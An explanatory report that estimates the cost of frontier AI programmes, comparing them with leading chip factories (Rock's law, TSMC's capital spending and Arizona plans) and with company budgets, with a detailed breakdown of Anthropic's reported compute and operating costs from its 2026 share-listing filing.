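# What frontier AI research costs, compared with chip factories and large-company investment

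## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier AI research is the work of building the most capable AI models, and it uses specialised chips, electricity, data and skilled labour in very large amounts. Forecasters want to know how much more money and how many more people an effort to build general-purpose AI would need, and whether a single company could supply them. One way to estimate this is to compare AI programmes with other expensive undertakings whose costs are better known. The best comparisons are leading chip factories and the yearly investment budgets of the largest companies.

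The term "general-purpose AI" has more than one meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote to inform policymakers, applies it to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, including the model behind ChatGPT. Forecasters who ask about resources usually mean more capable AI that can do most kinds of cognitive work, but they differ on how capable it must be. A system that handles most office tasks under supervision may cost far less to build than one that replaces office workers, so an estimate is of little use unless its author specifies what the system must be able to do.

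Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long* quotes the researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, asking "how much until AGI?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the more common name for the demanding sense. He thinks anyone with the money to buy enough compute could build it today. Compute means the processing that AI chips do, or the chips available to do it. His claim assumes that known methods would suffice if scaled up, which nobody has shown. Even if he is wrong, the cost still matters, because finding a better method would also require paying for researchers and experiments.

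### Why chip factories and large companies

A chip factory, or fab, makes integrated circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A leading fab uses the newest generation of manufacturing process. Fabs are a natural comparison for AI partly because private companies, with some help from governments, have to commit the money for them long before knowing what they will earn. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, quotes the chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC on his company's spending plans for 2026: "I'm also very nervous about it." He explained that a new plant takes two to three years to build, so spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year. An AI developer is in much the same position when it reserves chips for a model it has not yet designed.

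Companies also build chip factories repeatedly, so forecasters have a series of costs to work with. The best-known summary of that series is Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. Gordon Moore of Intel credited it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board, according to economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist.

The Manhattan Project, a popular alternative yardstick, offers one data point, and a government paid for it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* adds another reason to distrust that analogy: the cooling equipment of a giant data centre is visible from space, so nobody could run a project of this kind in wartime secrecy. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.)

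Spending on chip factories is much better documented than spending on AI research. Large chipmakers publish accounts, and the industry body SEMI publishes forecasts of equipment spending. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) describe AI developers as a "particularly opaque" part of the industry, because Google and Meta do not report the finances of their AI research units separately, and OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies.

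The analogy is limited because the outcome of AI research is harder to predict. A chipmaker starting a new plant has built many before and knows roughly what it will produce. An AI developer pays for training before it knows what the model will be worth, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out, and nobody has yet built general-purpose AI in the demanding sense. Chip factories can therefore show that companies organise and finance efforts of a certain size, but not that an AI effort of that size would succeed.

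Large-company budgets show the most that one firm could commit to AI research, though the same money has to cover everything else the firm builds. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that the high fixed costs of AI favour firms that can pay for big projects out of their own funds or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. A company that runs a global cloud business can also spread the cost of its chips over many other services.

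Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of a leading chip factory at tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's commitment for compute in 2026 is of the same order, and in May 2026 it put the world's AI capital expenditure at close to a trillion dollars a year. These sums are not yet comparable, because the factory figure is for a plant that will run for many years, OpenAI's commitment covers twelve months, and the world total combines the spending of many firms.

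### How a chip factory works

Chipmakers build a chip as a stack of very thin layers. *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*, Nenni's repost of a 2024 article by Brian Potter, reduces the work to four operations. Layering adds a film of material to the wafer, sometimes only one atom thick. Patterning coats the film with a light-sensitive substance, shines light on it through a patterned plate called a mask, and etches away the parts of the film that the pattern leaves uncovered. Doping fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts electricity. Heating repairs the damage that doping does to the crystal.

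The factory repeats these operations many times. Early integrated circuits needed five to ten masks and a few dozen steps, while a leading chip today may need 80 masks or more and thousands of steps. Machines then cut the wafer into hundreds of chips and package each one.

Much of a chip factory's building exists to support a clean room, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical Intel plant as having four levels, three of which support the clean room, where more than 1,200 tools process the wafers. By Intel's figures, the plant takes three to five years and about 6,000 construction workers to complete. The owner then has to learn to run it. The share of working chips on each wafer, called the yield, depends on know-how that rivals find hard to copy, and a plant with a poor yield loses money even if its machines are good.

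The usual measure of a plant's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month. The figure means little without the wafer's size and the process generation. Wafers in modern plants are normally 300 millimetres across (Quartz, 2026). Each new process generation has smaller components and needs new equipment. Names such as "3-nanometre" are labels for a generation and do not give the size of anything on the chip. Potter puts the features of a modern chip at around 50 nanometres wide.

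AI developers want chips from the newest generations because they save money. A 2020 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, found that doing the same AI work on older or general-purpose chips cost many times more. The report predates the current boom, but its point was about efficiency and does not depend on the size of the market.

Most firms that design AI chips don't own factories. Nvidia, the leading designer, has its chips made by a contract manufacturer, a company that produces other firms' designs. TSMC is the main one. This arrangement spread as plants became too expensive for most chip companies to justify with their own orders alone. A contract manufacturer keeps its machines busy by pooling orders from many customers.

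Switching between customers is fairly easy. In a reply under Nenni's post, an anonymous contributor who appears to know the trade explains that each batch of wafers carries an identifier, which the handling system uses to route the batch and each tool uses to load the right settings. To switch from an Apple chip to an AMD chip on the same process, the lithography machine swaps one mask for another.

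An AI developer pays for chip factories only indirectly, through the price of its chips, which covers part of the cost of several factories. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives an outside estimate that Nvidia accounts for only about 20 per cent of TSMC's capacity. A forecaster who added the price of a factory to the cost of an AI programme would count part of the money twice. This report therefore uses the factory as a project of known size against which to compare AI spending.

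### How a developer builds a model

A frontier AI programme is all the research, computing and staff that one developer uses to build its most capable general models. Outsiders do not see most of this work. Researchers try ideas on small models and then on larger ones, generate synthetic data (training material that other models write), and train some models that the company never releases. Many in the field call the experiments that prepare for a big model "derisking runs", because they test whether a method works before the company commits to it at full scale.

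The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. It starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds a neural network huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections whenever its output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the network. People write example answers or rate the network's attempts, and the network is also trained on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The report classes pre-training as highly compute-intensive and post-training as highly labour-intensive, though synthetic data is replacing some of the human work.

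When people quote the cost of training a model, they often mean only the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took less than half of the money that OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent on research compute, which includes experiments, synthetic data and training. A newcomer could in principle avoid much of the spending on exploration if it were a follower, meaning a company that reproduces what the leaders have already shown to work. A company trying to be the first to reach general-purpose AI would have no such results to reproduce.

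Once a model is finished, the developer runs it for users, which is called serving or, among engineers, inference. Serving uses the same kinds of chips as research, and recent "reasoning" models need more of them because they work through many intermediate steps before answering. Serving is a cost of selling the model rather than building it, but a developer's total compute bill usually includes both. Models also produce many practice answers during post-training. This is technically inference, but it counts as research compute here.

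### Capital, labour and the accounts

Economists divide the inputs to production into capital, which means long-lived things such as buildings, machines and chips, and labour, the work people do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's cost modelling, ranks chips as the largest part of the cost of developing a frontier model, with research staff next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a simple way to track the balance:

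$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending, including labour}} \times 100$$

The share should rise as AI systems take over researchers' work. That makes it difficult to use a multiple of today's staff to forecast how many people an AI effort will need.

Capital spending also includes labour. A building contractor counts the 6,000 people who build an Intel plant as workers, while Intel counts what it pays for their work as part of the plant's cost. The same is true of the engineers who built the machines inside. Any headcount therefore needs a clear definition of which workers it includes, and a comparison that counts construction workers for the factory must also count them for the data centre.

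Capital expenditure is the money a company spends in a year on long-lived assets. Running costs are what it spends on wages, rent, and things it uses up, such as electricity and materials. The distinction complicates AI comparisons because many developers rent their chips. OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024, as Epoch AI notes, so its compute was a running cost. The chips were capital expenditure for the cloud company that had bought them. Adding the two companies' figures counts the same hardware twice.

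National statisticians use another rule, which counts research and development as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues interpret this to mean that a training run on rented chips is investment in the national accounts, even though no asset appears under the developer's capital expenditure. "AI investment" can mean any of these things, or the venture capital put into start-ups.

Depreciation spreads the price of an asset over its useful life. For example, with equal yearly amounts, an asset that costs 100 units adds 10 units a year to costs if it lasts ten years, and 20 if it lasts five. The annualised capital cost is depreciation plus the return that investors expect on their money.

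A chip factory and a data centre with the same price can have quite different yearly costs if they are assumed to last for different lengths of time. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* spreads the cost of TSMC's plants over five years and calls that very conservative, since new leading plants stay profitable for longer. AI chips may age faster because better ones keep arriving and constant heat wears them out, although owners can move old chips to lighter work.

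### Measuring a data centre in gigawatts

The industry describes the size of an AI data centre by its electrical power. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about what the city of Seattle draws on average. Power is a better guide than floor area because the computing equipment is both the main expense and the main user of electricity, and because access to power largely determines where a company can build. The chips are packed so closely that one standard Nvidia cabinet of 72 processors draws more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre.

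Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle, the largest operating site it tracks, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026. IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware alone. To include cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon, which would bring the whole site to roughly 1,240 megawatts at peak (calculated from Epoch AI's figures). Some sources quote IT power and others quote total site power, often without saying which.

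Both numbers give the maximum power a site can draw, which may be more than it actually uses. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The owner of a gigawatt site can also divide its chips among many jobs and users, so a single training run there may use less than a gigawatt.

Power is also an imperfect measure of compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. Analysts therefore convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, according to Epoch AI. Converting between power and H100-equivalents requires an assumption about chip efficiency. For example, Epoch AI extrapolated the trend in chip efficiency to estimate that a hypothetical national AI project with 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand.

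### The order of the task

A forecaster first has to count the money and people behind a leading chip factory and a frontier AI programme, marking each figure as a plan, a reported fact, an outside estimate or arithmetic. Both then have to be put on the same basis, normally cost per year, because the price of a plant can't be compared directly with a developer's annual bill. The next step is to consider the limits on spending, which include a company's budget and the supply of chips, since developers can't buy more chips than factories have the capacity to make. The experience of developers that followed the leaders shows how much a late start can lower the cost.

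The question of what general-purpose AI would need is worth asking only after that. A forecaster who starts with that question, and treats the cost of a final training run as the cost of the whole programme, will underestimate the total cost several-fold.

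## Counting the money in a leading chip factory

Recent plans and estimates put the price of a leading chip factory between $10 billion and $28 billion. Machines account for 70 to 80 per cent of a modern plant's cost, according to Quartz, which cites an analysis in Brian Potter's newsletter Construction Physics. The rest must pay for the building and, presumably, the systems that keep it clean and supplied.

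### What the money buys

The building is the cheaper part, but it is still a large project. Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona, which began operating in 2020, covers 1.3 million square feet. ENR, a construction magazine, reports that more than 4,000 workers built it with 120,000 cubic yards of concrete and 12,000 tons of structural steel.

Fans and filters have to keep dust out of the clean room. The plant also needs equipment to purify water, because it may clean each wafer 200 times or more, according to Potter's 2024 article in Construction Physics, reposted by Nenni. Etching uses hydrofluoric acid and fluorine gases, so an exhaust system has to remove the fumes and make them safe. The electricity supply has to be unusually steady, since tiny changes in voltage can disturb the work. Intel counts 1,500 pieces of utility equipment in a typical plant, compared with 1,200 production tools.

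Intel says such a plant costs about $10 billion, though that figure probably describes an older generation of plants. If 70 to 80 per cent of that went on the 1,200 tools, the average tool cost about $6 million (calculated from Intel's and Quartz's figures).

Some tools cost far more than the average. A lithography scanner, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, costs on the order of $200 million according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. That is roughly the price of 30 average tools. It is consistent with the price of a scanner that uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows it to print finer patterns. The IET's figure is an outside one and is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

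A newer and more powerful version, called High-NA EUV, is already on sale, but TSMC, the leading chipmaker, plans to adopt it for production only from 2030, according to a Chinese account of its October 2026 results call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Chief executive C.C. Wei expects the technology to be mature by then and its cost to suit mass production. A firm can evidently stay at the frontier of chipmaking without buying every new machine as soon as it appears.

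### The price of a 2-nanometre plant

The most useful estimate for the current generation comes from the consulting firm IBS, which puts the cost of a 2-nanometre plant with a capacity of 50,000 wafer starts per month at around $28 billion (Morphy, *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*). That is $8 billion more than a 3-nanometre plant, which implies that the older plant costs about $20 billion. The IBS figure was a forecast, made before any chipmaker had put a 2-nanometre process into mass production.

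Because IBS stated the capacity, a forecaster can scale the price for a larger or smaller factory. The price, calculated from IBS's figures, rises from $400,000 for each monthly wafer start at 3 nanometres to $560,000 at 2 nanometres, an increase of 40 per cent. The 50 per cent in the headline of Morphy's article refers to the cost of the chips, which also depends on other factors.

IBS attributes the extra $8 billion to the additional EUV scanners a plant needs to maintain the same output. That explanation looks incomplete. At the IET's price, $8 billion would buy 40 scanners. According to the IET, a scanner prints one layer on one wafer about every 30 seconds, so even running half the time, it could print a layer on about 43,000 wafers a month. Forty more scanners could print over 30 extra layers on every wafer (calculated from the IET's figures), which is a lot for a chip that uses about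 80 masks in total. Some of the money probably pays for more expensive scanners and for the other tools that each extra layer requires.

Company plans fall in the same range, but they are harder to interpret. In Potter's article, Intel's two newest Arizona plants are projected to cost $15 billion each, and Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, $25 billion. ENR lists the same two Intel plants as a $20 billion project, or $10 billion each. The figure for one Intel plant can therefore vary by $5 billion, depending on which version of the plan a writer uses. Without knowing the capacities, a reader also can't tell whether Samsung's plant costs more than Intel's for the same capacity or is simply bigger.

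TSMC gave a newer figure in July, in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wei announced a further $100 billion for Arizona and said it would probably mean four or more additional plants. That would work out to an average of at most $25 billion per plant. However, Wei's count includes plants that package chips, so the average is not an estimate of what TSMC expects to pay for a plant that processes wafers.

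For a comparison with AI, $20 billion to $28 billion is a reasonable price for one large plant of either of the two newest generations. IBS's estimate is the only figure here with a stated capacity, and no chipmaker has confirmed it.

### Does Rock's law hold?

Potter's article supplies two endpoints for testing Rock's four-year doubling. A plant cost on the order of $4 million in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and Samsung's Texas plant had a projected cost of $25 billion in 2024. If the cost grew at a steady rate from $C_0$ to $C_1$ over $t$ years, the doubling time $T$ is

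$$T = \frac{t}{\log_2(C_1/C_0)}$$

The cost rose 6,250-fold from 1972 to 2024, or about 12.6 doublings in 52 years. That is one doubling every 4.1 years, very close to Rock's figure. The choice of modern plant makes little difference over such a long period. With a $10 billion plant, the bottom of Potter's range for a modern one, the doubling time is 4.6 years.

General inflation accounts for about three of the 12.6 doublings. Potter converts the original $4 million to about $31 million in 2024 dollars. On that basis, the cost doubled 9.7 times, or once every 5.4 years. The four-year doubling time is therefore too short for forecasts in constant dollars.

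The long-run average also combines two different rates of growth. Quartz puts the cost of a plant in 2015 at roughly $14 billion. Up to that year the doubling time was shorter than four years, but the increase from $14 billion to Samsung's $25 billion implies a doubling time of almost 11 years. If Rock's law had held after 2015, a leading plant would have cost about $67 billion by 2024. Two plants are weak evidence of a slowdown, especially if their capacities differ, but they are reason enough not to use Rock's law to estimate the cost of the next plant.

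| Comparison | Increase in cost | Years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million (1972) to $25 billion (2024) | 6,250-fold | 52 | 4.1 years |
| The same, in 2024 dollars | about 800-fold | 52 | 5.4 years |
| $4 million (1972) to $14 billion (2015) | 3,500-fold | 43 | 3.7 years |
| $14 billion (2015) to $25 billion (2024) | 1.8-fold | 9 | 10.8 years |
| 3-nanometre to 2-nanometre plant, equal capacity | 1.4-fold | 3 | 6.2 years |

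All the doubling times in the table are calculated from other people's figures. The IET also reports that Rock found in the late 1990s that the cost had risen from $12,000 in the late 1960s to $12 million. Those amounts are far too small for whole plants and may refer to single machines, so they do not belong in the test.

One objection to Rock's law is that plants have grown, so a modern one costs more partly because it makes more. The amount of concrete used at Intel's Arizona site gives this some support, though concrete is a crude measure of capacity. ENR reports that Intel expected to use 400,000 cubic yards on its two newest plants there, or 200,000 each, two-thirds more than Fab 42 needed.

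IBS's estimate is more informative here because it compares two generations at the same capacity, and the plant still becomes 40 per cent more expensive. TSMC began volume production at 3 nanometres in late 2022 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025, so the increase took about three years, which gives the 6.2-year doubling time in the last row of the table. Although this is one consultancy's estimate of a single generation change, it suggests that the cost of a given capacity is rising, but more slowly than Rock's law implies.

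The other objection is that the product has become vastly cheaper. Potter compares the first transistor radio, from 1954, with a recent computer processor. The radio's four transistors cost $2.50 each, or $29.03 in 2024 dollars. The processor has 9.9 billion transistors and sells for $650, so each costs less than a ten-millionth of a dollar. Shrinking the components lowered the cost of each transistor because far more of them fit on a wafer, but it also made plants more expensive because smaller components need more precise machines and cleaner surroundings.

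This limits what a forecaster can infer from Rock's law, but it doesn't refute the law, which concerns the price of a plant. The total a company must spend to stay in the business can keep rising while each unit of output gets cheaper. Anyone who compares AI spending with a chip factory is comparing that total, not the cost per unit.

### How long a plant takes

On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked Wei about a customer's plan to build its own chip factory. Wei replied that there were "no shortcuts". A new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, a stage the industry calls the ramp, so the whole process takes three to five years.

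What Wei said is broadly consistent with his own company's schedules, though he had an obvious interest in discouraging a rival. One exception is a second new 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. TSMC announced it in October 2026 and, 张 reports, plans to start volume production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Preparation may have begun before the announcement, and full output will come after volume production starts. Still, an experienced company building next to its existing plants can probably work faster than a newcomer.

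TSMC expected the rapid ramp-up of its 2-nanometre process to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. Its revenue for that half-year should be about $100 billion, based on its third-quarter result and fourth-quarter forecast, so the ramp-up would reduce gross profit by $3 billion to $4 billion (calculated from TSMC's figures). Estimates of what a plant costs to build do not include this reduction.

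The price of a plant also excludes the cost of developing the process it will use. On the July call, Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new technology, build the capacity for it and ramp it up. His example was A14, the generation after 2 nanometres, which TSMC plans to put into volume production in 2028. New generations have been arriving about every three years, so a company that needs five to seven years for each one has to work on at least two at once.

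### What it costs to stay at the frontier

An AI developer has to keep replacing its models, so its closest counterpart in the chip industry is a company that keeps building plants. TSMC is the best example because it leads the industry and publishes its accounts.

TSMC began 2026 with a capital budget of $52 billion to $56 billion. In April it said it expected to spend close to the top of that range, and in July it raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company left this higher budget unchanged on 15 October. The budget is a plan, but TSMC has already done most of the year's spending.

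TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, put capital expenditure over the previous three years at $101 billion, an average of about $34 billion a year. The 2026 budget is about 60 per cent of the three-year total. Some of the increase reflects higher prices. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October call, notes that tools, materials and labour have all become more expensive, although TSMC attributes most of its spending to long-term demand.

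TSMC says 70 to 80 per cent of its 2026 budget will go to advanced process technologies, about 10 per cent to specialty technologies, and the remaining 10 to 20 per cent to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. The advanced share comes to between $42 billion and $51 billion, enough for one and a half to nearly two plants at IBS's price (calculated from TSMC's and IBS's figures). In practice, TSMC spreads the money over many sites and several stages of construction.

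The company's building programme is much larger than that. In October Wei said that TSMC had nearly 20 plants in progress worldwide. The plan for the next several years includes 13 in Taiwan and another five or six overseas. If 18 plants cost $28 billion each, the total would be $504 billion, or about eight years of spending at the 2026 rate. Some will be packaging plants, which should cost less, but a programme of this size still implies larger budgets. TSMC has said that it will spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, but has not given a total. 张 collected outside forecasts for 2027 alone: $85 billion from Goldman Sachs, $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion from the analysts Bloomberg surveyed.

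The results that TSMC reported for the first nine months of 2026 show how these sums compare with its income:

| Period | Revenue | Capital expenditure | Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | Operating expenses as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $35.9 billion | $11.1 billion | 31% | 8.3% |
| Second quarter | $40.2 billion | $15.7 billion | 39% | 7.8% |
| Third quarter | $46.7 billion | $13.8 billion | 30% | 7.8% |
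| Nine months | $122.8 billion | $40.6 billion | 33% | 7.9% |

The capital expenditure shares and the nine-month row are calculated, and the other figures are reported. To reach the low end of its budget range, TSMC would have to spend more than $19 billion in the fourth quarter, much more than in any of the first three, so it may end the year near or below that level.

If TSMC spends its whole budget and its fourth-quarter revenue matches its forecast, capital expenditure will be 34 to 37 per cent of revenue in 2026. The share in 2025 was about 33 per cent, based on SemiWiki's figure of $40 billion to $41 billion for capital expenditure and the $122 billion of revenue in BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. Huang told analysts in April that revenue should grow faster than capital expenditure over the next several years "if we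 do our job right", but on the current budget capital expenditure would grow faster than revenue in 2026.

TSMC's research spending is harder to determine, but it was at most about $9.8 billion over the nine months. That is the total for operating expenses in the table (calculated from TSMC's figures), which include research, selling and administration. TSMC spent at least four times as much on plants and equipment as on research.

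Capital expenditure and operating expenses together took about 41 per cent of revenue. According to Conversable Economist, TSMC's capital expenditure alone is typically 30 to 50 per cent of revenue, and the total with research often exceeds 40 to 60 per cent. The 2026 share is low by that standard, even though the sums are the largest in the company's history, because revenue has grown very fast.

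TSMC could pay for all of this with cash from its own operations. Over the nine months, those operations generated about NT$2.4 trillion (New Taiwan dollars), and the company spent NT$1.29 trillion, just over half, on capital expenditure. It finished September with the equivalent of $126 billion in cash and securities. TSMC's example shows that one company can sustain spending of about $60 billion a year on frontier technology when it already has customers for the output. It is weaker evidence about a company that must spend that much before it has much revenue.

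### TSMC's plan for Arizona

TSMC's Arizona site is its largest project outside Taiwan. The company had already committed $165 billion to the site when Wei announced another $100 billion in July 2026, raising the total to $265 billion. Quartz describes the earlier $165 billion as covering six chip plants, two packaging facilities and a research centre. If the chip plants took all of that money, they would average $27.5 billion each, so the true average should be lower.

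TSMC has set no end date for spending that total, which is more than four times its company-wide capital budget for 2026. Analysts asked in July when it would spend the new money, and Wei said the company had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and customer demand.

Only part of TSMC's Arizona site has a timetable. TSMC has built the second plant and is installing the tools, with volume production at 3 nanometres due in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. The third plant could start contributing in 2028 at the earliest, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026). TSMC has also sent a team to assess sites in Texas but has not committed to building there.

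Plants outside Taiwan are less profitable for TSMC. It expects increasing production at its overseas plants to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more American plants start up. A 2-point drop would be about $3.5 billion on this year's expected revenue (calculated from TSMC's figures). Governments pay part of the construction cost. Wei said in July that TSMC receives government support but does not announce it, so TSMC may spend less of its own money than its announced commitments suggest.

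## Counting the money in a frontier AI programme

TSMC's accounts show what a leading chipmaker spends, but until recently no company whose main business is frontier AI had published anything comparable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results on 2 November and a share price range on 10 November. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so for now Anthropic is the best-documented case.

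People use "the cost of an AI programme" for at least four different amounts. The price of the final training run is the smallest, followed by the cost of all research compute. The developer's total yearly costs add serving, staff, marketing and everything else. Purchase commitments are promises to pay for compute in future years, and some of that compute does not exist yet. For Anthropic, the largest of these amounts is more than a thousand times the smallest:

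| Quantity | Amount | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | about $0.6 billion | first half of 2026 | illustration |
| Research compute, including internal use of Claude | at least $5.9 billion | first half of 2026 | outside estimate |
| All operating costs | $17.0 billion | first half of 2026 | calculated from reported results |
| Purchase commitments and leases | $900.9 billion | future payments, some as late as 2045 | reported by Anthropic |

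The first row is the weakest because it assumes that final runs took the same share of Anthropic's research compute as they did of OpenAI's in 2024, about a tenth.

### Anthropic's yearly costs

Anthropic's operating expenses came to $12.65 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of that, about three times as much as in 2024. Both grew so quickly in 2026 that a single yearly figure would hide most of the change:

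| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | All operating costs | Compute as a share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $12.7 billion | 58% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $6.4 billion | 53% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $10.6 billion | 52% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $17.5 billion | 56% |
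| Nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $34.5 billion | 55% |

The revenue figures, the 2025 costs and the third-quarter compute bill come from Anthropic, the last of these via TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. The operating costs for 2026 are revenue minus the operating result. Compute for the first half of the year totalled $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The split between the first two quarters is calculated from that total and compute's 48 per cent share of second-quarter revenue.

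If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic's operating costs for 2026 will reach about $52 billion, including $29 billion of compute (calculated from the table). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares $433 million in 2023 with the latest quarter, which is close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Multiplying one quarter by four gives the current pace of spending, which is useful for a company growing this fast, but Anthropic has never spent $40 billion on compute in a year.

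The third quarter was also unusual. In the amended filing, Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on two items, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. One was a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for a donation-matching programme, which is unrelated to building models. The other was $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which Anthropic says costs "significantly more" than compute reserved for several years.

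The compute bill rose by almost 80 per cent between the second and third quarters, partly because prices rose. Dwarkesh writes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips. He estimates that this is roughly twice the spot price, which is the price of renting chips without a long contract. The spot price had already risen 40 per cent since February. He argues that developers cannot rely on spot rentals because they need security and large connected clusters. This is a commentator's estimate from one contract, but it suggests that dividing a developer's compute bill by the lowest advertised price could overstate the number of chips it uses.

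Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to its costs. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The charge used no cash, so none of it paid for compute or researchers.

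By 30 September, Anthropic had used up only about $9 billion of its investors' money (calculated from RTTNews' figures). It had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). Customers paid for most of the company's programme, which cost $34.5 billion in nine months. When Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company "has spent very little money", that is fair as a description of what its backers have lost so far. A newcomer without customers would have to find the full $34.5 billion elsewhere.

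The filing can also be used to check the estimates that forecasters relied on before. Epoch AI had put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, working from projections in The Information, a technology news site. The reported figure was 30 per cent higher. This may be partly because the projections gave a loss before depreciation and similar charges, so adding revenue to that loss would leave those charges out. An error of this size matters when comparing two developers, but matters little when asking whether a programme costs billions or hundreds of billions.

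### How much compute goes to research

Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool for all its work and does not explain how it divides the cost among training, research and serving. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* therefore worked out the research part by subtraction. For the first half of 2026, in billions of dollars:

$$8.95 - 2.38 - 0.64 = 5.93$$

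The first number is the total compute and infrastructure cost, which Anthropic reported. The second is the cost of revenue, the accounting line for running Claude for paying customers. The third is an estimate of the most Anthropic could have spent on free access to Claude. Because Tom's Hardware used an upper limit for free access, the result is a lower limit for the remaining compute and infrastructure cost.

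The $5.93 billion is an outside estimate, and it covers more than research. It includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, some of which helps build the next model and some of which is ordinary office use that any business customer would also pay for. The estimate also depends on how Anthropic's accountants divide the cost of chips that alternate between training models and serving customers.

Even so, compute spending has clearly shifted towards training, research and internal use. The same method gives at least $1.20 billion for these in the first half of 2025. That spending grew nearly fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving paying customers rose 2.3-fold, from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion. Paying customers accounted for at most 44 per cent of the compute bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later. Including free users, serving could have taken up to 34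 per cent in 2026 (calculated from Tom's Hardware's figures). The Financial Times put paying customers' share at a similar level, about a quarter, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*.

Many people did not expect the share spent on serving to fall. Dwarkesh cited an Epoch AI estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went to serving, and thought the share had since risen to half or more. Anthropic's accounts show the opposite trend, but OpenAI may divide its chips differently. With more chips, Anthropic might also have served more customers and reported a higher share. The company says demand has exceeded its available compute, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the shortage held serving costs down.

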